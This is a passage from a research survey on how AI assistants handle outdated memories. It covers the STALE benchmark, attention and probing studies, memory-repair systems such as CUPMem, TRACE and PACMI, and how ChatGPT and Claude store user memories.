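A scheduling task from Guo and colleagues comes closer to testing a propagated conflict. Its logs include earlier plans that a later change in requirements can invalidate without mentioning them, and the model has to find the best plan under the current requirements. They ran this task and a similar booking task on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. With the full history, each model chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 tests. The other responses were invalid, cut off or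 lost to technical failures. These models could evidently trace a change to its consequences when the task stated the requirements and the rules for updating them. In the example of a person with a broken leg, the assistant has to supply the rule itself.

Stronger models still often failed when they had to work out the current state from a long chain of changes. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then asked what one slot contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine more of its responses reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the input listed the final contents of the slots, so they understood the question and could find the answer in the input.

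## Evidence from attention, stated beliefs and reasoning traces

A model that plans a bike route with both notes in its input may have barely used the note about the leg, or may have used it but given more weight to the cycling note. To find out which, researchers examine the calculations inside open models, ask models to state what is true, and read or edit the reasoning some models write before answering.

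### Attention to the old and new conversations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its *activations*, and recalculates the list in dozens of successive layers. In each layer, *attention heads* mix in information from other tokens. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and mixes in more information from tokens with larger weights.

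A model can attend only to earlier text, so it can't revise its activations for the cycling remark when it processes the later message about the broken leg. It can connect the two while processing that message or the question that follows.

Chao and colleagues looked for both kinds of connection in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Let $a_\ell(u, v)$ be the weight that token $u$ gives to token $v$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over the layer's heads. The attention from one stretch of text $X$ to another stretch $Y$ is then

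$$s_\ell(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{u \in X} \sum_{v \in Y} a_\ell(u, v)$$

This is the share of attention that an average token in $X$ gives to all of $Y$. Position alone can affect attention, so the baseline repeats each measurement with the unrelated conversation next to the relevant one.

Attention from the question to both the old and the new conversation was clearly above this baseline. Attention from the new conversation back to the old one was much weaker and close to the baseline. The models therefore showed little sign of connecting the two facts when they processed the new one. This suggests that a model resolves the conflict, if at all, when it processes the question.

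Chao and colleagues also compared the attention that the question $Q$ gave to each conversation:

$$r_\ell = \frac{s_\ell(Q \to \text{new})}{s_\ell(Q \to \text{old})}$$

Correct answers tended to have a higher ratio than wrong ones, especially in the middle layers. The models handled propagated conflicts worse than same-attribute conflicts, and attention from the question to the new conversation was also weaker in propagated conflicts.

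These comparisons used at most 20 cases per group, and some groups must have been smaller, because Qwen3.5-9B passed only 15 of the 200 dependent tasks with propagated conflicts. Chao and colleagues left out stale-premise requests because the models passed too few of them.

The ratio may also reflect how easy a case is. An update that is obviously relevant to the question could both attract more attention and be easier to use. A large attention weight doesn't prove that a token influenced the answer either, and Chao and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

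The missing connection between the two conversations is also weak evidence. The score averages over every token in the new conversation, and conversations in STALE average about 3,000 tokens, so a connection made by a few words would barely change the score. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) also describes Qwen3.5-9B as a mixture of ordinary and linear attention. Linear attention doesn't produce the weights that the score uses, so the score probably misses some of the routes information could take.

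### Interventions inside the model

Researchers test what causes a model's answer by changing something inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. They also train *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

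Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used probes to test when models update their representation of a changing situation. Each prompt described objects in seven boxes, gave instructions to add, remove or move objects, and then asked for the contents of one box. If CodeLlama-13B had kept a running record, probes on its final token should have located every object. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes' accuracy stayed below 30%, against about 12% by chance. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, against 50% by chance. The model apparently gathered the relevant facts only once the prompt specified which box to report.

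Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar process by patching four Gemma and Llama models. In their task, box R holds a rabbit and box S a sock, and the text then swaps the contents. The models mostly kept the original pairings in their activations and applied the swap when the question arrived. In a Gemma model, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Attention did influence the answer in this task. Copying the attention pattern of one group of heads from a run with a different arrangement shifted the model's preference strongly toward the object in the other position.

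Low direct attention to an update doesn't prove that the update had no effect, because information can also reach the answer indirectly. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested statements such as "My dog's name is Pepper" on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Blocking attention from the answer to the name removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the input, and did so only when the block covered the last few layers. The rest of the information had reached the answer through other tokens.

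If models gather facts only when they receive a question, its wording probably affects which facts they gather. This could be another reason for the low scores on stale-premise requests. Nobody seems to have tested this by intervening on a model's activations.

Models can also discard too much. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object from one box worked by suppressing the object's name everywhere. They used this finding to predict errors, which they then confirmed. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* reports a related problem in ten open models. In its test, a candidate won because they had priority, and the user then withdrew that priority. The models answered correctly 93.1% of the time when someone else should now have won, but only 46.7% of the time when the same candidate should still have won because they also had the highest score.

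Attention-blocking tests did not identify a consistent cause. When the same candidate should still have won, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking attention to the model's earlier answer barely changed it. The other three datasets showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of blocking.

When the input contains a conflict, patching can make a head that only detects the conflict appear to resolve it. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that replacing the head's activations with those from a conflict-free run removes the need to resolve anything.

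Studies of outdated facts learned in training find clearer effects. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, patching a single layer changed the outdated answer in 72% to 85% of cases. But the outdated and current facts were both in the model's weights, so the result may not apply when both are notes in its input.

No causal experiment published by early December 2026 appears to cover implicit updates. The swaps, removals and retractions above are all stated outright, and none requires a model to infer, for example, how a leg cast would affect someone's commute. Much of the causal work on explicit updates also remains to be done. Chattaraj and Raj, who found that earlier values interfered with later ones in all 39 models they tested, list disabling attention heads as a future experiment.

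### Ways to misuse a retrieved memory

Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, used attention to diagnose individual failures. Their agents did household chores, science tasks and online shopping in text simulations, and each agent had a record of an earlier task as its memory. The researchers identified the five attention heads that gave the most attention to the relevant part of the memory, then measured how much attention each part received before every action.

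They sorted failures into three types:

- *Attended but wrong*: the agent attended to the relevant part but still chose the wrong action. In one case it attended to a step about heating a mug but opened the microwave instead, apparently because the memory also contained misleading wording about opening it.
- *Missed relevant memory*: the relevant part was in the input but got little attention at the critical moment.
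- *Distracted by irrelevant memory*: other parts got as much attention as the relevant one, or more, and suggested the wrong action.

All three failures happen after retrieval, and each could occur in the commute example. The reader might attend to the note about the broken leg and still suggest the bike, give that note little attention, or give the cycling note more attention than the broken-leg note. STALE's averages can't show how common each failure is.

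Hong and colleagues checked that their measure tracked actual use of the memory. Removing the 20% of the memory with the highest attention scores clearly reduced performance, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores had little effect.

A language model then rewrote the memories according to the diagnosis. Across six combinations of model and environment, rewriting with the attention data raised scores by 3 to 10 points over rewriting from the text alone. The gain over other memory methods came mainly from missed and distracting memories. For memories that the agent attended to but misapplied, a method that summarized past tasks without attention data did better. The fault in those cases was often the memory's wording, which is visible without looking inside the model.

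These memories are instructions for doing a task rather than facts about a person. A misleading instruction is wrong from the start, whereas the cycling note was accurate when the user wrote it. The categories are useful for describing stale answers, but the results are weak evidence of how often each type occurs in an assistant's memory.

### Reported beliefs that don't determine actions

STALE found models that correctly reported a change but failed a task that depended on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a comparable gap in a much simpler setting in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. They estimated the model's beliefs by training probes on its activations and by asking it direct questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left.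 They also interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move.

The preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions with such reports, which covered six facts: whether each of the four neighboring cells was a wall, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. At least one of the six reports changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of the 682 changes (2.1%). The model switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of these.

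This is weaker evidence of a gap than it may seem, because the grid doesn't change while the model reasons, so a correct report should stay the same. The six facts also don't determine the shortest route, so the model may simply have been reconsidering its plan. Three other decisions are more direct examples, because the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved toward it anyway. But Okcu and colleagues drew these decisions from a small set weighted toward failures, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

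Their numerical measure, the *belief-action gap*, is the expected value lost by choosing action $a$ instead of the best action given the model's estimated beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the probability of each possible state $s$ according to the probes, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $g$ is the value of a state, inferred from the model's choices. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probes identified the exact position in 34.8% of new states before reasoning but only 13.1% after. So reasoning seems to have improved the fit between beliefs and actions without making the beliefs more precise. However, the inferred values are rough. They predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing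 among four directions.

A grid-world agent is only partly comparable to an assistant with memory. It receives the full current grid at every step and no history, so it has no stale facts to reject and nothing to retrieve. But in both cases, the input contains the information the model needs, and a correct answer to a direct question doesn't guarantee a suitable action.

They also share a measurement problem. Okcu and colleagues collected the reports in separate runs, and point out that a question may bring out information the model didn't use when acting. STALE also gives the model its state question and dependent task separately, so a model that passes the question and fails the task may never have worked out, while planning the commute, that the user couldn't cycle.

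Models can also leave information in their activations unused. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model challenged none of the false premises in a set of general-knowledge questions. When told to challenge false premises, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. When a probe on the model's activations was used to decide when to give that instruction, the model challenged about 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. The activations therefore contained some information about which premises were false. If the same is true of stale premises about a user, a model could accept one even when its activations contain evidence against it.

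### Reasoning at the moment of action

Editing the grid-world model's written reasoning changed its actions far more often than editing its activations did. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was at least 95%. When they instead edited the activations by adding a direction associated with a move, the model made the intended switch in 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random direction.

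Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether reasoning helps an agent notice that an earlier note is out of date. Their agents had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a message announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. These updates are closer to implicit ones than those in the box tasks because the agent must infer the new value, although the message still names the file and announces the change.

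Qwen3-8B broke a lock in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete files when it acted without reasoning, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each action. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

In another experiment, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later message implied that it had since been locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 of 75 cases when its earlier notes were left out, and in 31 of 75 when they were included. The input contained the full history of events in both conditions, so the stale notes caused the additional errors.

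With the notes included, reasoning reduced the errors from 31 to 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had been switched earlier, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. Numbering the announcements reduced such errors from 26 to 13 in a rerun, so the model had probably confused some of the events. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers to direct questions about the locks also favored the outdated value.

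Reasoning helps only if its content is right. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agents followed it even though their own history contradicted it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect in question answering. Qwen3-14B's answers followed the evidence in only 14.1% of cases on one dataset and 10.7% on another when the model continued from reasoning that conflicted with the evidence. The rates rose to 60.1% and 40.7% when a separate call produced the answer. An assistant that starts its reasoning from the cycling note may therefore stick with the bike route even when its input mentions the broken leg.

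In the file task, Mouseli and Moayedi gave agents an accurate table of every file's lock and location and had them act without reasoning first. The table did not provide the same benefit as reasoning. For these small models, at least, being given the current facts was not enough to make them act on those facts.

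## Repair experiments: deciding which memories are still valid

Assistants may give stale answers because nothing in the system decides which of two conflicting memories is still valid. If so, deciding this before the reader model answers should make stale answers rarer. In 2026, researchers built several systems that do this, and the results are evidence about both the cause of stale answers and possible fixes.

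### How CUPMem handles the broken leg

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, to accompany the STALE benchmark. It stores memories in a form with 33 slots across ten domains, such as health, finances and transport, rather than as a loose collection of notes. Six slots, including the user's home location and means of commuting, normally hold one current value, and the others can hold several. Each memory has a date, the text that supports it and a status of either active or stale.

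For the cyclist, the design works roughly like this:

1. **Extract the new state.** After the first conversation, a language model files "cycles to work" under the means of commuting. After the accident, it files "has a broken leg" under the current state of health. It records the situation that follows an event, not the event itself.
2. **Update the same slot.** The system compares the new fact with memories in the same slot, then adds it, refines or replaces an old value, or does nothing. Nothing in the health slot conflicts with the broken leg, so the system simply adds it. Many memory systems would stop here.
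3. **Search for affected slots.** A model predicts which other parts of the form the change could touch. Chao and colleagues give the example of a health limitation that undoes an old routine filed under transport. The cycling memory therefore comes up for review even though it shares no wording with the message about the leg. A limited search of all the slots looks for anything the prediction missed.
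4. **Decide.** A model judges each memory under review. It can keep the memory, mark it stale, replace it with a new value, or mark the slot as unknown. "Unknown" suits the cyclist, because the leg rules out the bike without showing how the user will travel instead.
5. **Answer from what is still valid.** When a request arrives, the system lists what the request takes for granted and checks each assumption against the form. A request for a scenic bike route assumes that the user cycles, so the system rejects that premise. The reader answers from the active memories, not from a raw list of search results.

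CUPMem keeps stale memories as a record of the past, but it searches only active memories when looking for those affected by an update. If the user later says that the cast has come off, the memory of the cycling habit would probably not become active again.

### A large but uneven gain

CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% on STALE in May 2026. The same model without a memory system scored 8.7% on histories trimmed to fit its context window. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models that read the full history, scored 55.2%. CUPMem passed 91% of state questions about same-attribute conflicts and 89% of those about propagated conflicts. It also passed 78% of stale-premise requests involving same-attribute conflicts and 75% of those involving propagated conflicts, while no other memory system passed more than 1.5% of stale-premise requests.

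CUPMem did much worse on dependent tasks, passing 32% for same-attribute conflicts and 43% for propagated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the full history, passed 71% and 55% of the same tasks. In at least 59% of the same-attribute cases, CUPMem correctly reported the change but failed the task that depended on it. The judge was too strict on these tasks, but correcting for that would raise CUPMem's scores only to about 38% and 52%.

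One possible reason is that the premise check helps only when a request assumes something false. A dependent task contains no false assumption, so the system has to work out which slots matter without a cue from the request, and GPT-4o-mini then has to apply them. "Unknown" slots may also contribute, because they give the answering model nothing to plan from and its answers are then too vague to pass STALE. They are unlikely to be the main reason, though, because same-attribute conflicts usually supply a new value and CUPMem did even worse on those.

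CUPMem changes how the system stores memories, decides between them, searches them and checks requests. Chao and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so we can't tell which of them produced the overall gain. CUPMem cost about $0.37 per case, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, but higher spending alone doesn't explain the gain, since A-MEM cost $0.38 and scored only 5.1%.

Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed form is the design's main limitation. They wrote it without using the benchmark's cases and froze it before testing, but the same team designed both the form and the benchmark, and the two fit together well. One of the ten domains is weather and environment, which is an odd priority for a general assistant but provides the clue in two of STALE's published examples. Pets and software subscriptions are also on STALE's list of attributes but have no slot of their own.

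### Two outside tests

In September 2026, Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMem on 60 of STALE's propagated cases with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-122B. CUPMem scored 80.6% overall, while ordinary retrieval with the same model scored 33.3%. CUPMem passed 85% of stale-premise requests and 75% of dependent tasks.

The design therefore also works when other researchers run it, and its weakness on dependent tasks seems to come largely from GPT-4o-mini. The comparison is rough because the judge was different and a score of 75% on 60 cases has a margin of error of about 11 points. CUPMem used about two million tokens per case, roughly nine times as many as ordinary retrieval.

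CUPMem did badly in the other outside test. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, compared eight memory systems on four sets of medical questions, with Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 as readers. They ran CUPMem's released code with its default settings, and it came last in seven of the eight comparisons. On simulated patient-doctor conversations, for example, it scored 20.4% with GPT-5, while the other systems scored between 28.1% and 52.9%.

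Haghifam and colleagues describe this as a test outside the domain CUPMem was built for. The form has one slot for the current state of health and two for its consequences, which leaves very little room for a patient with several conditions, changing doses and years of laboratory results. Many of the questions are also about the past. The result shows that the form does not transfer to medical records, but it is weak evidence about whether deciding which memories are still valid is a good idea.

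Haghifam and colleagues explain that CUPMem had to process each patient's full history because the medical benchmarks lack "oracle-marked conflict sessions". This implies that in the STALE tests, CUPMem received some indication of which conversations contained the conflict, which a real assistant would not have. CUPMem probably didn't just skip the other 48 conversations, since it cost about 18 times as much per case as LightMem, which processed all of them. But if the marks helped in some other way, CUPMem's original score of 68.0% is too high.

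### Checking old memories before using them again

TRACE, designed by Xiong and colleagues, decides whether a memory is still valid at a later stage than CUPMem does. It is meant for teams of AI agents in which one agent leaves, its teammates change the plan, and the agent then returns with old memories. TRACE compares those memories with a record of everything that happened while the agent was away.

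The method first removes memories that a later entry explicitly replaced. A model then scans later events for any that could undermine a remaining memory, and a separate check tests whether each one does. If a user who commutes by bike later gets a leg cast, the scan would pair the two facts, and the check would determine whether the cast rules out cycling for the task at hand. The agent receives only memories that pass the check and are relevant to the rest of its task.

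Xiong and colleagues converted STALE's 200 propagated cases to this form. The table compares TRACE with the best of five simpler policies. CUPMem was not one of the five. All figures are percentages.

| Reader | Overall: best simpler policy | Overall: TRACE | All three questions right: best simpler policy | All three questions right: TRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 88.8 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
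| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.9 | 54.4 | 11.6 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0 | 52.3 | 18.0 | 39.0 |

Xiong and colleagues also tested TRACE with Qwen, removing one part at a time. Without the step that looks for implicit conflicts, the overall score fell from 52.3% to 26.5%, slightly below the 28.3% for ordinary retrieval. This is the most direct evidence that unresolved conflicts cause many of the stale answers, because removing that step alone eliminated TRACE's advantage. However, the step also adds model calls, and they have not yet compared it with an equal amount of other checking.

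TRACE did not consistently improve results on Memora, a benchmark in which later messages explicitly replace old information. This also fits the diagnosis, since ordinary systems can already resolve those conflicts.

The benefit depends on how many questions require choosing between conflicting memories. Haghifam and colleagues compared their system, STAM, with a version that kept every memory and never decided which were out of date. With Qwen3-4B as the reader, STAM scored only 0.8 to 3.2 points higher across the four medical benchmarks. Most questions in those benchmarks test other abilities, such as recalling a test result or explaining a treatment. An assistant that identifies outdated memories may therefore seem only slightly better in everyday use, even if it avoids some serious mistakes.

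### Following recorded links

Searching every slot or every later event for possible conflicts takes a lot of computation. If a system records what each memory depends on, it can follow those links instead, as truth maintenance systems do. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with PACMI.

When new evidence arrives, a model compares it with existing memories and marks those the evidence directly replaces as superseded. PACMI then follows the links from each superseded memory, marking claims it supported as "needs verification" and decisions that used those claims as "historical only". For instance, if a hotel that the user planned to book sells out, the old note about availability is superseded, the claim that the hotel is an option needs verification, and the booking plan becomes historical only.

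Wang and colleagues wrote 100 cases with three questions each, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the reader. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, an A-MEM-style system 90%, and a CUPMem-style system 80%. The CUPMem-style system left out the search for affected slots, so its score is not a fair test of CUPMem.

Following the links contributed little to PACMI's lead. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six old memories, and the reader almost always received the new evidence, so it could usually work out the consequences itself. Links might matter more in a large store. Removing the check for false premises, and the correction it adds to the prompt, had a much larger effect, raising errors on the 100 stale-premise questions from 3 to 50.

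The benchmark also supplied the links between memories and the conditions they depend on, and building those links is the hardest part of the problem. PACMI can detect that a broken leg undermines the bike commute only if the commute is already linked to the user's ability to ride. Wang and colleagues describe building such links from ordinary text as unsolved.

### Matching keys and trusting the latest entry

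Several designs use less compute by filing each fact under a *key*, such as "user, home city", and looking for conflicts only among facts with the same key.

The simplest version is a *last-write rule*, which always uses the newest value. It needs no model to choose between values and gives the same result every time. It works well when messages state new facts outright. Qin and Lu (2026) found in *Memory of Memory* that numbering stored facts in order of arrival was enough for a Qwen3-4B reader to answer 90% to 94% of FactConsolidation's single-fact questions correctly. Their more elaborate design, MoM, scored 88% to 95%.

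The rule's weakness is that it follows the later timestamp regardless of the evidence, as *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out. If a user jokes about moving to the moon, the rule makes the moon their home address.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) show in *TEPA* that the rule can also fail when a change is unannounced. They simulated an agent that learned from experience which tool worked for each type of task, then, without telling the agent, reversed which tools worked. Simple programs rather than language models made the agent's choices, so the results reflect only how each memory system handled the reversal.

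After the reversal, stale memories were worse than none. An agent that kept every memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The last-write rule also scored 21.0%. It saved only successful experiences, so the old tool stayed in memory until the agent happened to succeed with a new one.

TEPA instead counts the outcomes that support and contradict each memory. It revokes a memory when too many outcomes under the same key contradict it, and keeps the revoked entry in an archive. It succeeded 95.0% of the time. This method suits a tool that an agent tries repeatedly, but may be less suited to facts that a user mentions only once, such as a broken leg.

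MoM also works by key, but it distinguishes more cases than a last-write rule. A new value can replace an old one because the world changed, show that the old one was wrong, or stand beside it as an unresolved alternative. In one test, two reports gave different locations for the same object, and a later check settled which was right. MoM recorded both reports and, after the check, gave the correct location 97.9% of the time. A reader that received the raw reports usually detected the conflict, but gave the correct location only 57.1% of the time at that point.

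Keys can handle some implicit updates. If the extraction model reads a message about utilities in Portland and writes "home city: Portland", the change becomes an ordinary conflict between two values. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, the new value had to be inferred from a two-step description, and MoM still answered 92.9% of the questions correctly.

Matching memories by key misses propagated conflicts. The broken leg and the bike commute have different keys, so the system never compares them. The table shows what each design would need to detect the cyclist's change.

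| Design | How it connects a new message to an old memory | Could it connect the leg to the commute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUPMem | A model predicts which slots are affected | Yes, if the form has slots for both |
| TRACE | A model scans later events for threats to each memory | Yes |
| STAM | Similarity search and medical links | Possibly, but tested only on medical records |
| PACMI | Dependency links | Only if it already has the link |
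| MoM | Matching attribute names | No |
| TEPA | Identical keys | No |
| Last-write rule | Identical keys | No |

### Dropping beliefs that still hold

A system that retires outdated memories can also retire valid ones. Suppose an assistant believes that a user doesn't need a parking space at work because they cycle and because they don't own a car. If the user breaks a leg, they can't cycle, but they still don't own a car, so the assistant should keep the belief.

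Language models often misjudge which memories are still valid. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, published in November 2026, tested ten open models on a candidate-selection task. The models usually changed their answer when they should have, but when other evidence still supported their answer, they kept it in only 46.7% of cases.

Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the score from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less. It added 8.6 points on this task for the five models that received such instructions, and 3.2 points on average across four tasks. Further training greatly improved performance on the type of task used in training, but only modestly on other types.

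These results matter for the repairs because CUPMem, TRACE and STAM all rely on a language model to decide which memories to keep. A model that rejects a conclusion because one of the reasons for it was withdrawn would retire too many memories. The tests used fairly small open models and withdrew the evidence explicitly, so they don't show how often a current frontier model would make this mistake with a user's memories.

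STALE doesn't test for over-revision, so we can't tell from CUPMem's 68.0% how many valid memories it retired. Haghifam and colleagues measured over-revision in STAM, using simulated patient conversations. STAM identified 53.9% of the memories that newer ones had replaced, and its rate of wrongly archiving current memories was 7.6%. A fixed rule that let new entries replace old ones for most kinds of fact did worse on both counts, at 28.6% and 17.6%. STAM made these decisions with a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so a larger one might do better.

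One version of MoM over-revised. When two retrieved messages seemed to give old and new values for the same thing, it dropped the older message. This reduced stale answers to questions about changed facts. But when a user asked how many films they had watched, it treated each new film as an update that replaced the last. Accuracy on questions that required combining several facts fell from 29.3% to 15.2%.

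An agent can lose valid memories without its answers becoming less accurate. Xiong and colleagues built another test in which the returning agent's old memories were still valid in half the cases and out of date in the other half. With Qwen, discarding every old memory gave 96.4% correct answers, slightly more than TRACE's 94.3%. That policy kept none of the valid memories, while TRACE kept 96.0% of them and rejected 98.8% of the invalid ones. The agent could often answer correctly without its memories, so answer accuracy did not reflect the loss.

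### Deciding early or late

CUPMem, MoM and TEPA decide which memories are valid mainly when new information arrives. TRACE does this later, when an agent needs its old memories again, and PACMI does part of the work at each stage. The timing affects the resources a system uses, how easily it can recover from mistakes, and how much information it has when it decides.

Deciding early takes computation for every message, including the many that no later question will depend on, whereas deciding late takes computation for every question. PACMI made at most one extra model call per update and one per question, so its 100 updates and 300 questions needed 400 calls. CUPMem's computation per question looks especially high in the STALE tests because each history served only three questions. An assistant that answered hundreds of questions from the same memory would use less per question.

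Deciding which memories are still valid at answer time becomes harder as history accumulates. In the 60-case comparison, TRACE's overall score fell from 73.3% for the shortest absences to 43.3% for the longest, while its token use roughly doubled. Qin and Lu found a similar problem when one fact changed many times. After eight changes, MoM still gave the current value every time because it had updated the record after each change. A reader that had to work out the order from retrieved messages was right only 25.0% of the time. It was right 94.3% of the time when given the same messages in the right order, so most of its errors came from failing to work out the order.

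Those changes were easy to recognize. In natural-sounding conversations, deciding at write time which values were current worked less well than deciding at read time. On 78 questions about changed facts, MoM answered 52.6% correctly when it relied on values settled at write time, and gave the old value for 33.3% of questions about replaced facts. When it instead retrieved the original messages and dropped outdated ones at read time, it answered 65.4% correctly and gave the old value 10.9% of the time.

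The write-time version failed partly because its small extraction model missed changes that users mentioned in passing and stored the same attribute under different names. A larger extraction model still spread 20,141 facts across 18,050 keys, so most new values had no old value to replace. Such write-time mistakes do more damage than a missed conflict at read time because they affect every later answer instead of just one.

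A memory system can recover from a mistaken update if it keeps old values and can reopen them. In another of Qin and Lu's tests, a false update replaced a correct value, and the user later withdrew the update without repeating the original. MoM restored the original in every case where it had recorded the false update. A version of MoM that deleted replaced values never did, and neither did Graphiti, which keeps old values but has no operation for reopening them.

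Systems also need old values to answer questions about the past. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of historical questions correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. On a set of questions about hospital records, Haghifam and colleagues found that hiding STAM's archived memories lowered GPT-5's score from 85.3 to 53.5 out of 100.

Deciding which memories are still valid when a new message arrives is hard mainly because the user's later questions are unknown. A broken leg affects the user's commute, gym membership, ski trip and choice of a third-floor apartment, but not a plan to buy a better bike in the spring. A single "stale" label on the cycling memory would be right for tomorrow's commute but wrong for the new bike. If the system decides at read time, it only has to judge whether the leg matters for the current request. But it must first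 find the message about the leg, and a request for a commute plan gives it little reason to look for that message.

Combining the two could avoid some of these problems. When the message about the leg arrives, the system could flag possibly affected memories, attach the message as the reason, and decide whether they are still valid only when a request requires it. PACMI's "needs verification" label is close to this, although its tests supplied the links in advance. CUPMem can find affected memories without such links, but it usually decides their status immediately. No published test appears to have combined CUPMem's search with delaying the decision until a question is asked.

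## Memory in products people use

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publicly describe what their assistants store and what users can delete, but give less detail about how an assistant chooses between an old fact and a new one. The evidence is more direct for the memory software that developers build into their own products, because outsiders can run the code and inspect what it stores.

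### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, kept a list of saved facts. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that rereads a user's chats and writes memories from them. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from around June 2026, introduced a more capable version of this process and acknowledged that the original saved memories "tend to go stale over time".

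In OpenAI's example, a user is planning a trip, and the memory reads "You're going to Singapore in July". After the trip, the process rewrites it as "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to suggesting takeaway food near the user's home. This revision is sensible because it keeps the trip as a fact about the past. It is also easy, because the memory contains a date that the process only has to compare with the calendar. A memory such as "cycles to work every day" is harder to revise because it has no known expiry date.

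OpenAI tests this ability with requests whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. *Windows Report* published the company's scores in *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The article lists a score for long-term accuracy, which probably comes from the same test and rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the 2026 one. If it is the same test, about a quarter of the answers still failed. The score doesn't show how many of those answers relied on an outdated fact, or how ChatGPT would do on a change it had to infer from an unrelated remark.

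By late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* described two versions of the feature. "Improved memory" continually updates a broad summary of the user, while the older version keeps a list of separate items. Users with the summary can type a correction into it, and those with the list can edit or delete items. Some plans also include a version history of saved memories.

Rewriting the summary doesn't remove the old fact from the original chats, files, or connected apps such as Gmail, which ChatGPT can still use. To remove a saved fact completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any other source that mentions the fact. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up.

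Users can't fully check what ChatGPT will draw on, either. OpenAI states that the memory summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still draw on. An answer may come with a list of sources, but the list may be incomplete. So a cyclist who finds no mention of cycling in the summary can't be sure that ChatGPT won't use the old commute in a later answer.

### Claude

Anthropic changed Claude's memory on August 25, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now saves facts while the user is chatting, in short files organized by topic. If the user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts with the new date. Users can read, edit or delete each file.

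The previous version, which some Enterprise customers still had in late August, rebuilt a single summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that deleting a chat removed its contents from the old summary, but under the new design, memories from a deleted chat stay in the files until the user deletes them separately. The old summary worked a little like a truth maintenance system, where a belief disappears along with its support.

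A default setting could produce the cyclist's bad commute plan. Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects, including health, unless the user turns that option on. Under the default, Claude would probably save that the user cycles to work and leave out the broken leg. Weeks later, its memory would contain the outdated fact and nothing to correct it. The default makes sense for privacy, but it excludes the kind of fact that often changes what a person can do.

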